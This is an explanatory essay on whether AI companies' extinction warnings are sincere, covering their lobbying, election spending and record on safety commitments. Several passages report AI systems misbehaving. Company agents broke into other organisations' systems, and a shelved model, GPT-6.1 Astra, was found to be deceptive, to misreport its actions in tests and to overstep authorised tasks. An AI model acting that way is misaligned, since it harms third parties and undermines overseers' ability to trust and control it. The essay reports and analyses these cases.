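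Trump also rejected the danger itself. He wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and intelligent president, which the country already had (The Journal, *Trump dismisses AI fears as a ‘hoax’*). He compared the warnings to those about climate change and said that limits on AI would please only China. His objections were political and didn't identify a mistaken step in the extinction argument, so his posts are better evidence about what his administration would do than about the risk. Vance acknowledged that AI had risks and said the administration was concerned about them. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, accused the companies of hiding the dangers rather than exaggerating them. He said they had "lied from the beginning about the dangers" and were only now having to admit it.

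### What the companies have lobbied for

Goble suggests asking who could afford to comply with the proposed rules, which is easier to examine than anyone's motives. OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory safety rules, with common tests, independent assessments and incident reports (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The rules would apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and would exempt start-ups. Lehane also says that safety policy shouldn't become "open-weights policy by another name", and that OpenAI has signed a letter supporting open models.

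As written, the proposal would cost OpenAI more than its small rivals, the opposite of what the regulatory capture theory predicts. It could still protect OpenAI from a fast-growing start-up, which would have to pay the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. Signing a letter about open models also takes little effort. The text of the bills that OpenAI's lobbyists support matters more.

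OpenAI has changed its position on those bills. It once opposed SB 53, a California law that requires developers of the most capable models to be more open about safety. The law didn't require OpenAI to disclose its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company asked the state in August to extend the law to models still in training. The new duty would cover only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

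Lehane then endorsed four more California bills, some of which he admitted OpenAI had not endorsed before. One sets rules for AI auditors, and another creates a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks. A third protects children who use companion chatbots. The fourth requires companies that synthesise genes to screen their orders, which would cost a chatbot company nothing. All four had already passed the legislature and were awaiting the governor's signature, so OpenAI's support came rather late to make much difference.

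Anthropic took a bigger risk in 2025, when it lobbied members of Congress to vote against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. This angered White House officials (Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*) at a time when most technology companies were trying to please the new administration. In March of that year, Axios (2025) had reported that the leading AI companies had moved from begging for regulation and warning of danger to talking confidently about growth and beating China. The regulatory capture theory doesn't easily explain this shift, because it implies that companies would have no reason to drop a useful argument. But the shift doesn't reflect well on the companies either, because the danger presumably hadn't gone away when the government changed.

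Spending on lobbying has grown quickly. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $2.11 million and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, a record for each company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These amounts are still modest for Washington, where Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

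Federal lobbying filings list the subjects a company raised, but as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out, they don't show whether the company supported or opposed each provision, or whether it got its way. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in July that the companies had lobbied as much to deter regulation as to win government support for the industry (PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026)). If she is right, companies were warning in public while resisting rules in private, which would be hypocritical but wouldn't be the kind of regulatory capture that Dossier describes.

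Even where we know a company's position, it often fits more than one motive:

| What the company did | Reading if it wants to shut out rivals | Reading if it fears the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic fought the federal bill against state AI laws | Many state laws are hardest on small companies | States were passing rules while Congress was not |
| OpenAI opposed SB 53, then asked for a stronger version | It wanted a say in a law it could no longer prevent | Its own models' break-in changed its mind |
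| OpenAI lobbied for antitrust protection when rivals share information | Competitors could coordinate to protect their position | Developers could warn each other about dangerous behaviour |
| OpenAI asked for federal rules that exempt start-ups | Successful start-ups would face the cost later | The largest models are the most dangerous |

### Opposite sides in the midterms

Election spending is more informative, because the main donors linked to OpenAI and Anthropic funded opposite sides. Leading the Future, a political funding network that wants light federal regulation, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First Action, which wants stricter rules, had raised $80 million. Half of that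 came from Anthropic, which gave about nineteen times what it spent on lobbying in its record quarter.

The two groups took opposite sides when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, ran for Congress. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him and Public First spent $15 million to support him. He lost. In the November elections, 10 of the 17 congressional candidates whom Public First backed won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48, many of whom were in safe seats.

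The companies say they are independent of these groups. But *'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, and that Lehane had reportedly helped to conceive it. Another $100 million was tied to a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI. If strict rules would shut out OpenAI's competitors, a big investor in OpenAI should want them. Perhaps the firm cares more about the many smaller companies it has invested in, or expects strict rules to cost OpenAI money.

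A joint plan to win strict regulation looks unlikely, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was paying to prevent it. This evidence counts less against the theory that Anthropic alone wants such rules for commercial reasons. Brockman cancelled a further $25 million gift in September, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, either because he had changed his mind or because the gift had become embarrassing.

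The September campaign's first federal result was a promise by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to regulate themselves. At the White House on September 29, they agreed to internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Trump described the agreement as morally binding, but no law enforces it, so it doesn't keep any competitor out of the market.

### A slowdown they could not avoid

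Bremmer also thinks that AI companies have a financial reason to encourage a slower pace. They need enormous data centres, and are struggling to finance and build them as local opposition grows. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes the same suspicion, that AI leaders want to slow their massive spending on a race nobody can win, though it is dismissive of talk of corporate conspiracies. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, told the companies to "go ahead and pace the frontier", and doubted that their motives were "purely altruistic" (The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as ‘hoax’*).

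The theory that a developer calls for a slowdown because it is short of money also explains why it would ask its rivals to slow down. If it slowed down alone, it would fall behind, whereas an agreement would preserve its position. Investors would also respond much better to a slowdown explained by caution than to one explained by a lack of money.

But this theory fits awkwardly with Bremmer's other suggestion. Investors who buy shares in a fast-growing company want growth, so calling for the whole industry to slow down is an odd way to excite them. Different people could have these two motives, or one person could have them at different times, but they can't both be the main explanation for one essay. The theory also can't explain the warnings of 2014 and 2015, when there were no language models to cause a shortage of data centres.

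There is little evidence that shortages of money or computing power motivated companies' support for a slowdown in September 2026. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that no company supporting Amodei had named a model it would delay, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models that month. A company that was out of money or computing power might have struggled to do that. But companies spend the money for a new model months before releasing it, so a shortage might not have shown yet. The best test would be to compare each company's finances and construction plans with its enthusiasm for slowing down. The theory predicts that the companies with the worst shortages would be the most enthusiastic, and nobody has shown that.

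### People with nothing to sell

Alexander argued in October 2026 that all of these theories are "clearly false". His first piece of evidence is that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and he cites AI Impacts' latest survey, Hinton and Bengio. He also cites people who left the companies. Paul Christiano quit OpenAI in 2021, founded a nonprofit, and later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

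Alexander's second piece of evidence is that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. He also reports that in 2017 Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise the company on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed to OpenAI's executives that AI labs form a coalition to avoid a catastrophic arms race. According to Hedley, Brockman kept returning to how to raise more money. Amodei's 2026 plan for companies to slow down together therefore resembles an idea that people he worked with discussed nine years earlier, in a private meeting with no customers present.

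The early warnings are strong evidence against the claim that the companies invented the danger to make money, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they now use it to make money. A company can sincerely worry about a danger and still welcome a law that shuts out a competitor. The early warnings show that the worry is real, but they don't explain why a company supports one law over another or publishes an essay in one month and not the next.

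The surveys also don't show that people outside the companies are "just as worried" as employees, because nobody has put the same questions to a representative sample of employees. But many people with no shares in Anthropic or OpenAI reached similar conclusions, which is enough for Alexander's main point.

His remaining argument is that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". The public, the markets and the president have reacted badly, which gives this some support. But companies sometimes pursue bad strategies, so a plan's failure is poor evidence that it never existed.

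### How much an act can reveal

People who gave up money are more persuasive than people who signed a statement, because giving up money is a costly signal. An act is a good signal of belief if believers are much more likely to do it than people who are pretending. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose that 100 of 200 company leaders sincerely believe AI could cause extinction and the other 100 don't. Suppose also that 90 of the sincere leaders and 80 of the insincere ones would sign a public warning, because signing requires little of them. Of the 170 signers, 90 would be sincere, so learning that a leader signed raises the chance that they are sincere from 50% to only 53%.

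Suppose instead that the leaders could give up something valuable, and that 40 of the sincere ones and 5 of the insincere ones would do it. Of those 45, 40 are sincere, or 89%. The act is much more informative, even though most sincere leaders wouldn't do it. Because most of them wouldn't, failing to do it doesn't prove much. Of the 155 leaders who keep the valuable thing, 60 are sincere, or 39%.

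Neither the 53% nor the 89% bears on whether the warning is true. All 100 sincere leaders could be wrong.

The result depends heavily on how many insincere people would do the same thing. If the act brought some reward, so that 20 insincere leaders did it instead of 5, the chance that a leader who did it was sincere would drop from 89% to 67%. In one real case, Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in Anthropic shares. But Coxon kept his OpenAI shares, and one critic expected him to find another well-paid job in AI safety almost immediately. The sacrifice was still probably large, and it is hard to see what an insincere person would have gained from it.

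Anthropic's roughly $40 million for Public First Action is harder to interpret. A company that merely wanted to look responsible could have done so for less. But spending that much is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company wouldn't expect to get the money back, and one that expected strict rules to shut out its rivals might consider it a good investment.

Kokotajlo and Coxon gave up money, or risked it, which is evidence of their own sincerity. It is also some evidence about their former colleagues, whom Coxon described as earnest believers, but it reveals little about Altman or Amodei, who have stayed. Delaying or shelving a valuable model would be more relevant evidence of the leaders' sincerity than publishing another essay.

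### Sincere and mistaken

David Karpf, who writes the newsletter *The Future, Now and Then*, accepts that the people giving the warnings are sincere, but he doesn't believe the warnings. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026), published two days after Coxon resigned, he writes that giving such warnings "isn't just marketing hype", though he thinks they produce hype as a by-product.

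Karpf's explanation is that nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the rationalist community, a movement that grew online among people trying to reason more clearly. Their friends, careers and fortunes are all in it, he says, and they have talked each other into the same extreme conclusions. He calls them ideologues rather than impartial experts. Even Dossier agrees that most people who warn about AI are "genuinely sincere", though it calls the version of the warning offered by companies like Anthropic commercially useful (Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*).

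If Karpf is right about the community, one part of Alexander's case is weaker, because people who learned an argument from each other are not independent witnesses, even if only some of them work for AI companies. But the explanation can't cover everyone, since few of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey were particularly interested in the social impact of very capable AI. Where people got a belief also doesn't show that it's false. Karpf would still need to say which step of the extinction argument fails, which he mostly doesn't do in this essay.

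He is more convincing about trust. He expects Altman, Musk and Amodei to say whatever suits them and to abandon any promise that becomes inconvenient, because each believes that humanity's fate depends on his own company winning. This is consistent with calling them sincere. Sincerity about the danger could even make a leader less trustworthy, because someone who honestly believes that only he can be trusted with a dangerous technology has a strong reason to break a promise that would let a rival overtake him.

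Karpf goes too far when he says that these people don't think governments should regulate them. Lehane had asked for mandatory federal rules the day before, and Anthropic had been defending state laws for more than a year. Karpf could reply that such requests are easy to make, or that the companies want governments to adopt rules the industry has written. He has little faith in the current US government either, so he would rather slow the industry by opposing data centres.

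### The sceptics' interests

Many of the people who deny the danger also have money at stake. A slowdown would probably reduce Nvidia's chip sales, and its head, Jensen Huang, is among the best-known critics of the warnings. Nvidia's spending on federal lobbying rose from $640,000 in 2024 to about $6 million in 2025, and its 2026 spending had passed that total by the end of September. In the third quarter, it spent slightly more than Anthropic.

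Dossier lists Palantir, which sells AI software, as an ally against the "doomers" and praises Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Salesforce for opposing broad restrictions on open models. Some of these companies build such models or products based on them. Andreessen and Horowitz are among the largest investors in AI. LeCun, as Alexander points out, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Altman accused a direct competitor of fear-based marketing. Trump has a political interest, since he has promised that AI and data centres will be the greatest engine of economic development in history.

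The sceptics could still be right. Huang may sincerely think the alarm is excessive, and Amodei may sincerely think it is justified. But anyone who dismisses Amodei because he would profit from regulation should also dismiss Huang, who would profit from its absence. That would leave mostly academics, who have less money at stake but also disagree with one another.

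## Company commitments compared with company conduct

Outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it later did, even though they can't observe its leaders' motives. This comparison mainly tests whether the company deserves trust.

### How to audit a promise

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They agreed, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish reports on them, and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). No law enforces the commitments, and parts of them are vague. One includes "protecting children", and people could easily disagree about whether a company had done that.

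*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies on the eight commitments. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the White House's own words, and defined what would count as proof for each. On the promise to empower trust and safety teams, for instance, a company had to name such a team and publish evidence that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. The researchers then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave the company one point for each question on which they found the required proof.

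Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 363, or about 76%. Companies earned the point roughly half the time, so two people guessing at that rate would have agreed on about half. The whole team settled the 117 disagreements by discussion. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The scores varied even more between commitments:

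| Commitment | All 16 companies | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made images and sound | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Testing by simulated attack | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
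| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |

All 30 points count equally, so a company can make up for a poor score on testing for dangerous abilities or protecting model weights with a good score on labelling pictures. The first two matter far more to someone worried about extinction.

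### What the scores miss

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate proof that a company kept its promise, though it may have done so. Anthropic got zero for addressing society's greatest challenges, although its chief executive is well known for writing about curing diseases with AI. Companies also have a good reason not to disclose how they protect their models' weights, since the details would help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems but reply that these were public promises and that nearly every company could disclose more without harming itself.

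The opposite error is to reward a company for what it publishes. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with a child-safety organisation, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. Companies that make no images or sound could get all four points for labelling them because the promise didn't apply, and Apple's total score was four points.

Differences in disclosure alone could produce large gaps in audit scores. Suppose two companies each keep 24 of 30 promises, but one publishes proof for 90% of those 24 and the other for only half. The first would score 72% and the second 40%. In the real audit, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74% and the other ten companies averaged 41%. We can't tell how much of that gap comes from conduct and how much from disclosure.

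A single grade can also change the results noticeably. Wang and colleagues give the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in one place and 23% in another, depending on whether Palantir, a software company, gets zero or the full three points. The same difference moves Palantir's total from 37% to 47%.

A point also does not show that the promise had any effect. All 16 companies published reports of what their models can do, but a company trying to sell a model would do that anyway.

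### Trackers of the Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made promises that were easier to check. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define the level at which the company considered risks intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. The British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that more organisations joined later.

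METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the frameworks that companies have published. An early version included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, graded what the companies had written. Most of the signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had missed at least one part of what they promised, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). A company that missed one part may still have met others, and Meta and xAI are both on METR's list.

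Both trackers are useful, but they mainly check documents. Each company decides which risks are intolerable, so a company with lax limits can keep its promise more easily. Nobody can see whether a company will obey its framework until a model comes close to one of the limits.

### The AI Safety Index

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a panel of experts rates each company's safety practices, whether or not the company promised them. A company that made no promises can therefore still fail the index.

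The July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index covered nine companies. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three scores: 2.66 (C+) for Anthropic, 2.28 (C) for OpenAI and 2.01 (C) for Google DeepMind. On the usual American scale, a B− begins at 2.7 and a C+ at 2.3, so Anthropic and OpenAI narrowly missed the next grade up. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and failed, as did DeepSeek and Mistral. eWEEK cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model behaves in use.

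The institute both grades companies and campaigns for a slowdown, so low grades help its case. The panel's experts are academics and governance specialists, which gives some protection against bias, but the institute runs the index and publicises the results. For the previous edition, in December 2025, the panel used public material and answers to a questionnaire, which only five of the eight companies returned (Fortune, 2025). A company that doesn't reply gives the panel less to judge, so its grade probably depends partly on how open it is.

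That edition gave every company a D or an F for "existential safety". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the reviewers found it jarring for companies to pursue superintelligence without a plan for managing it safely. These grades are harder to dismiss for companies whose own leaders warn about extinction, even for someone who thinks superintelligence is science fiction and would not otherwise expect such a plan.

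The July panel also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Three of those four companies hold the top three places, so a company can get a good grade even after weakening or dropping a commitment.

### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

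In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Compute is computing power, which AI researchers need for nearly every experiment.

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, when the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised it, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Sam Altman responded that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI said it would spread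 the team's work across its other research groups.

It is hard to prove that OpenAI broke this promise, because the four years don't end until July 2027 and OpenAI never published the amount of computing power it was promising a fifth of. The promise was also much smaller than it sounds, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had "to date". If a company's computing power triples every year, a fifth of what it has today will be less than 1% of what it has in three years. OpenAI could conceivably have used that much for safety work elsewhere in the company. But the team for which it made the promise apparently didn't get the computing power and no longer exists, and OpenAI has never published figures showing that it kept the promise some other way.

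### Anthropic's right to change its mind

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a major developer, in September 2023. The policy described levels of increasingly dangerous capability and the precautions each would require. If Anthropic's models reached a level before the required precautions were in place, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

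Anthropic has rewritten the policy several times. In May 2025, about a week before it released its first model under the stricter third level, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by employees who already had access to the systems that handle the weights. The biggest change came in February 2026, when a new version dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic instead promised regular public reports on risk, and a delay under much narrower conditions. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors raced ahead. OpenAI had already added a similar exception to its own policy in April 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

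The best defence of such revisions is Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), which predates most of them. It compares safety frameworks to the first version of a software product. Karnofsky argues that nobody yet knows how to measure these risks properly and that waiting for mature research could take decades, so companies should publish rough commitments early, see what goes wrong and improve them. He is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, but his argument doesn't depend on either fact.

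This seems a good reason to replace a badly designed test or move a threshold that turned out to be misplaced, but a much weaker reason to remove the pause. Competition was already evident before 2026, and a promise to stop matters only when stopping is inconvenient. Kaplan may be right that pausing alone would achieve little, but in that case Anthropic should not have promised to do it.

Anthropic didn't formally break its word, since its policy always allowed amendments and Anthropic published them. Anyone who audits the company against only the current version will find no breach, because the problem is the change in the policy. The audit also has to include the older versions.

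Anthropic now has two frameworks. Mowshowitz notes that it wrote one to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it. He takes this as a sign that a company will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and keep a different one "for real".

### Google's late report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. In 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish such reports for all significant new public releases. It published a six-page report on 16 April.

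Google said that the March version was experimental and that it would publish full documentation when the model became generally available. Critics objected to the delay and found the report inadequate. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the documentation meagre and saw it as part of a race to the bottom on safety. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them.

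Google's defence relies too heavily on calling the release "experimental". Members of the public could already use the model, and a safety report is most useful before they do. If a company could postpone its reports by calling a release experimental, the promise would have little force. The breach was small, though, and there is no evidence that the weeks without a report hurt anybody. A yes-or-no audit would probably have missed it, because an auditor who looked in May would have found a report and marked the commitment as met.

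### The model OpenAI did not release

The clearest counterexample came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and tended to go beyond the tasks people had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

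Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the trade-off behind these results. The new model was less likely to stop before finishing a task, which users want, but the same persistence sometimes led it to use outside tools and services when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to find the right balance.

Shelving a model just before launch presumably costs a company sales, so it is to some extent a costly signal. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where a new model would have been useful. But a company that cared only about its customers and its legal bills might also have held this model back. Businesses don't want software that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, and OpenAI's agents had already broken into other organisations' systems that summer.

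OpenAI's loss from cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was also limited. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company would keep the underlying base model and retrain it for later versions of GPT-6. The base model was the most expensive part of the product.

OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and announced the result, so outsiders could not have caught it if it had decided otherwise. Jain said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original report didn't name the evaluations, so others can't hold the next model to the same standard. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, was asking a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, and suggested that Altman could join the request if he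 had meant what he said about slowing down.

OpenAI's record on disclosure in the same months was worse. Independent researchers found further incidents involving its agents and say the company knew about them but did not disclose them, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Altman also decided to delay OpenAI's public share offering until 2027, citing safety, according to the same report. This is another apparent sacrifice, but the delay may have financial reasons too.

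### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The day after OpenAI shelved the model, it and five other companies signed the accord with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the four layers of control that they agreed to:

1. Internal controls monitor each frontier model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemicals.
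2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

On paper this is an improvement on 2023, because it requires someone to look for failures and someone senior to hear about them. Banks have similar arrangements. But a company could have all four layers and still build something very dangerous, because the layers deal more with who must check the controls than with what level of risk is too high. Neither Infosecurity Magazine nor Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* mentions a deadline or any duty to publish what the auditors find. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

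Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This summary describes the politics fairly but omits the outside auditor.

The companies agreed to make sure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. This clause is easier to check than the rest because victims outside the company can report a break-in even if the company would rather not. Anthropic had already reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. Further incidents would be good evidence that the controls had failed.

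### Amodei's second essay

Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026. On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, he reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The delay would be longer if he wasn't satisfied by January.

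Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using any newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones. It has moved dozens of engineers from improving models to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

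Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He wants laws that require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, and that let the government block dangerous models. They would also impose a 60-to-90-day wait before a much more capable model could help build its successors.

Reactions were mostly about whether six weeks is a long time. Amodei calls it substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated the delay's effect using its model of AI progress. Lifland reports that, in this model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The figure is so small because Anthropic is delaying one training run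 but continuing its research, and the January run can use any better methods its staff find in the meantime.

The waiting periods come out better. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
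|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

A 14-day wait can cause a total delay of more than 14 days because it applies to every new model. But the total is less than the sum of the waits, because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposal would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September.

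These estimates all come from one group's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The model also assumes that AI will greatly accelerate AI research, and anyone who doubts that has less reason to trust its estimates to the nearest day. The figure of two or three days also doesn't cover everything the delay was for. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time. Both assessments of the delay could be right, because six weeks may be a serious setback for Anthropic in its race with OpenAI and still make very little difference to the world, since there are other developers.

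Lifland welcomed the essay but thinks it doesn't go nearly far enough. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, then a serious attempt at an international agreement. From the other side, the founder of an AI video company complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but none about aligning the officials who would control it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) covers Amodei's industry critics at greater length.

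Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts, which is the most useful objection for an auditor. Outsiders can't check the 14-day rule either, because it exempts safety work and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. The company released new models on 9 November, shortly before its shares went on sale.

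Investors didn't seem to mind. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16% on the day of the essay, though Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. Six weeks was also less than Anthropic had given up before. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Amodei had defended the company in October by listing costly decisions it had made for safety, including holding back Claude Mythos for four months and turning away companies under Chinese control. Anthropic chose the examples itself, so they can show that it sometimes gives up money for safety but not how often, and Mowshowitz thinks it sometimes doesn't.

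### What makes a commitment checkable

These cases suggest four things to look for in a promise: a date, a threshold, an outside verifier, and a consequence for breaking it. Few of the promises have more than two.

| Commitment | Date | Threshold | Outside verifier | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing power, 2023 | July 2027 | 20% of an unpublished amount | None | Bad publicity |
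| Anthropic's pause, 2023 | None | Dangerous abilities that Anthropic defined | None with power to enforce it | Anthropic could amend the policy |
| Safety frameworks, Seoul, 2024 | February 2025 | Each company sets its own | Trackers, from public documents | Bad publicity |
| White House Accord, 2026 | None reported | None reported | An outside auditor | None in law, though Trump called it "morally binding" |
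| Anthropic's waiting period, 2026 | 14 days after training | Whether a model advances the frontier | None required | None |

A deadline is easy to include in a commitment, and it lets outsiders check whether a company has kept it without access to the company's computers. In February 2025, xAI published a draft safety framework and said it would finish a revised version within three months. The Midas Project noticed in May that xAI had missed the deadline. xAI published the new version in August.

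A threshold should be a number that the company can't easily reinterpret. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models that predict text better than a certain level until they had reached a concrete goal in understanding and monitoring AI. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that this would help, and that it would be harder to game than a company's written argument that its model is safe, but that it could still be gamed. The paper gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, since ordinary text contains Zs, so it could stay within the limit and be just as dangerous.

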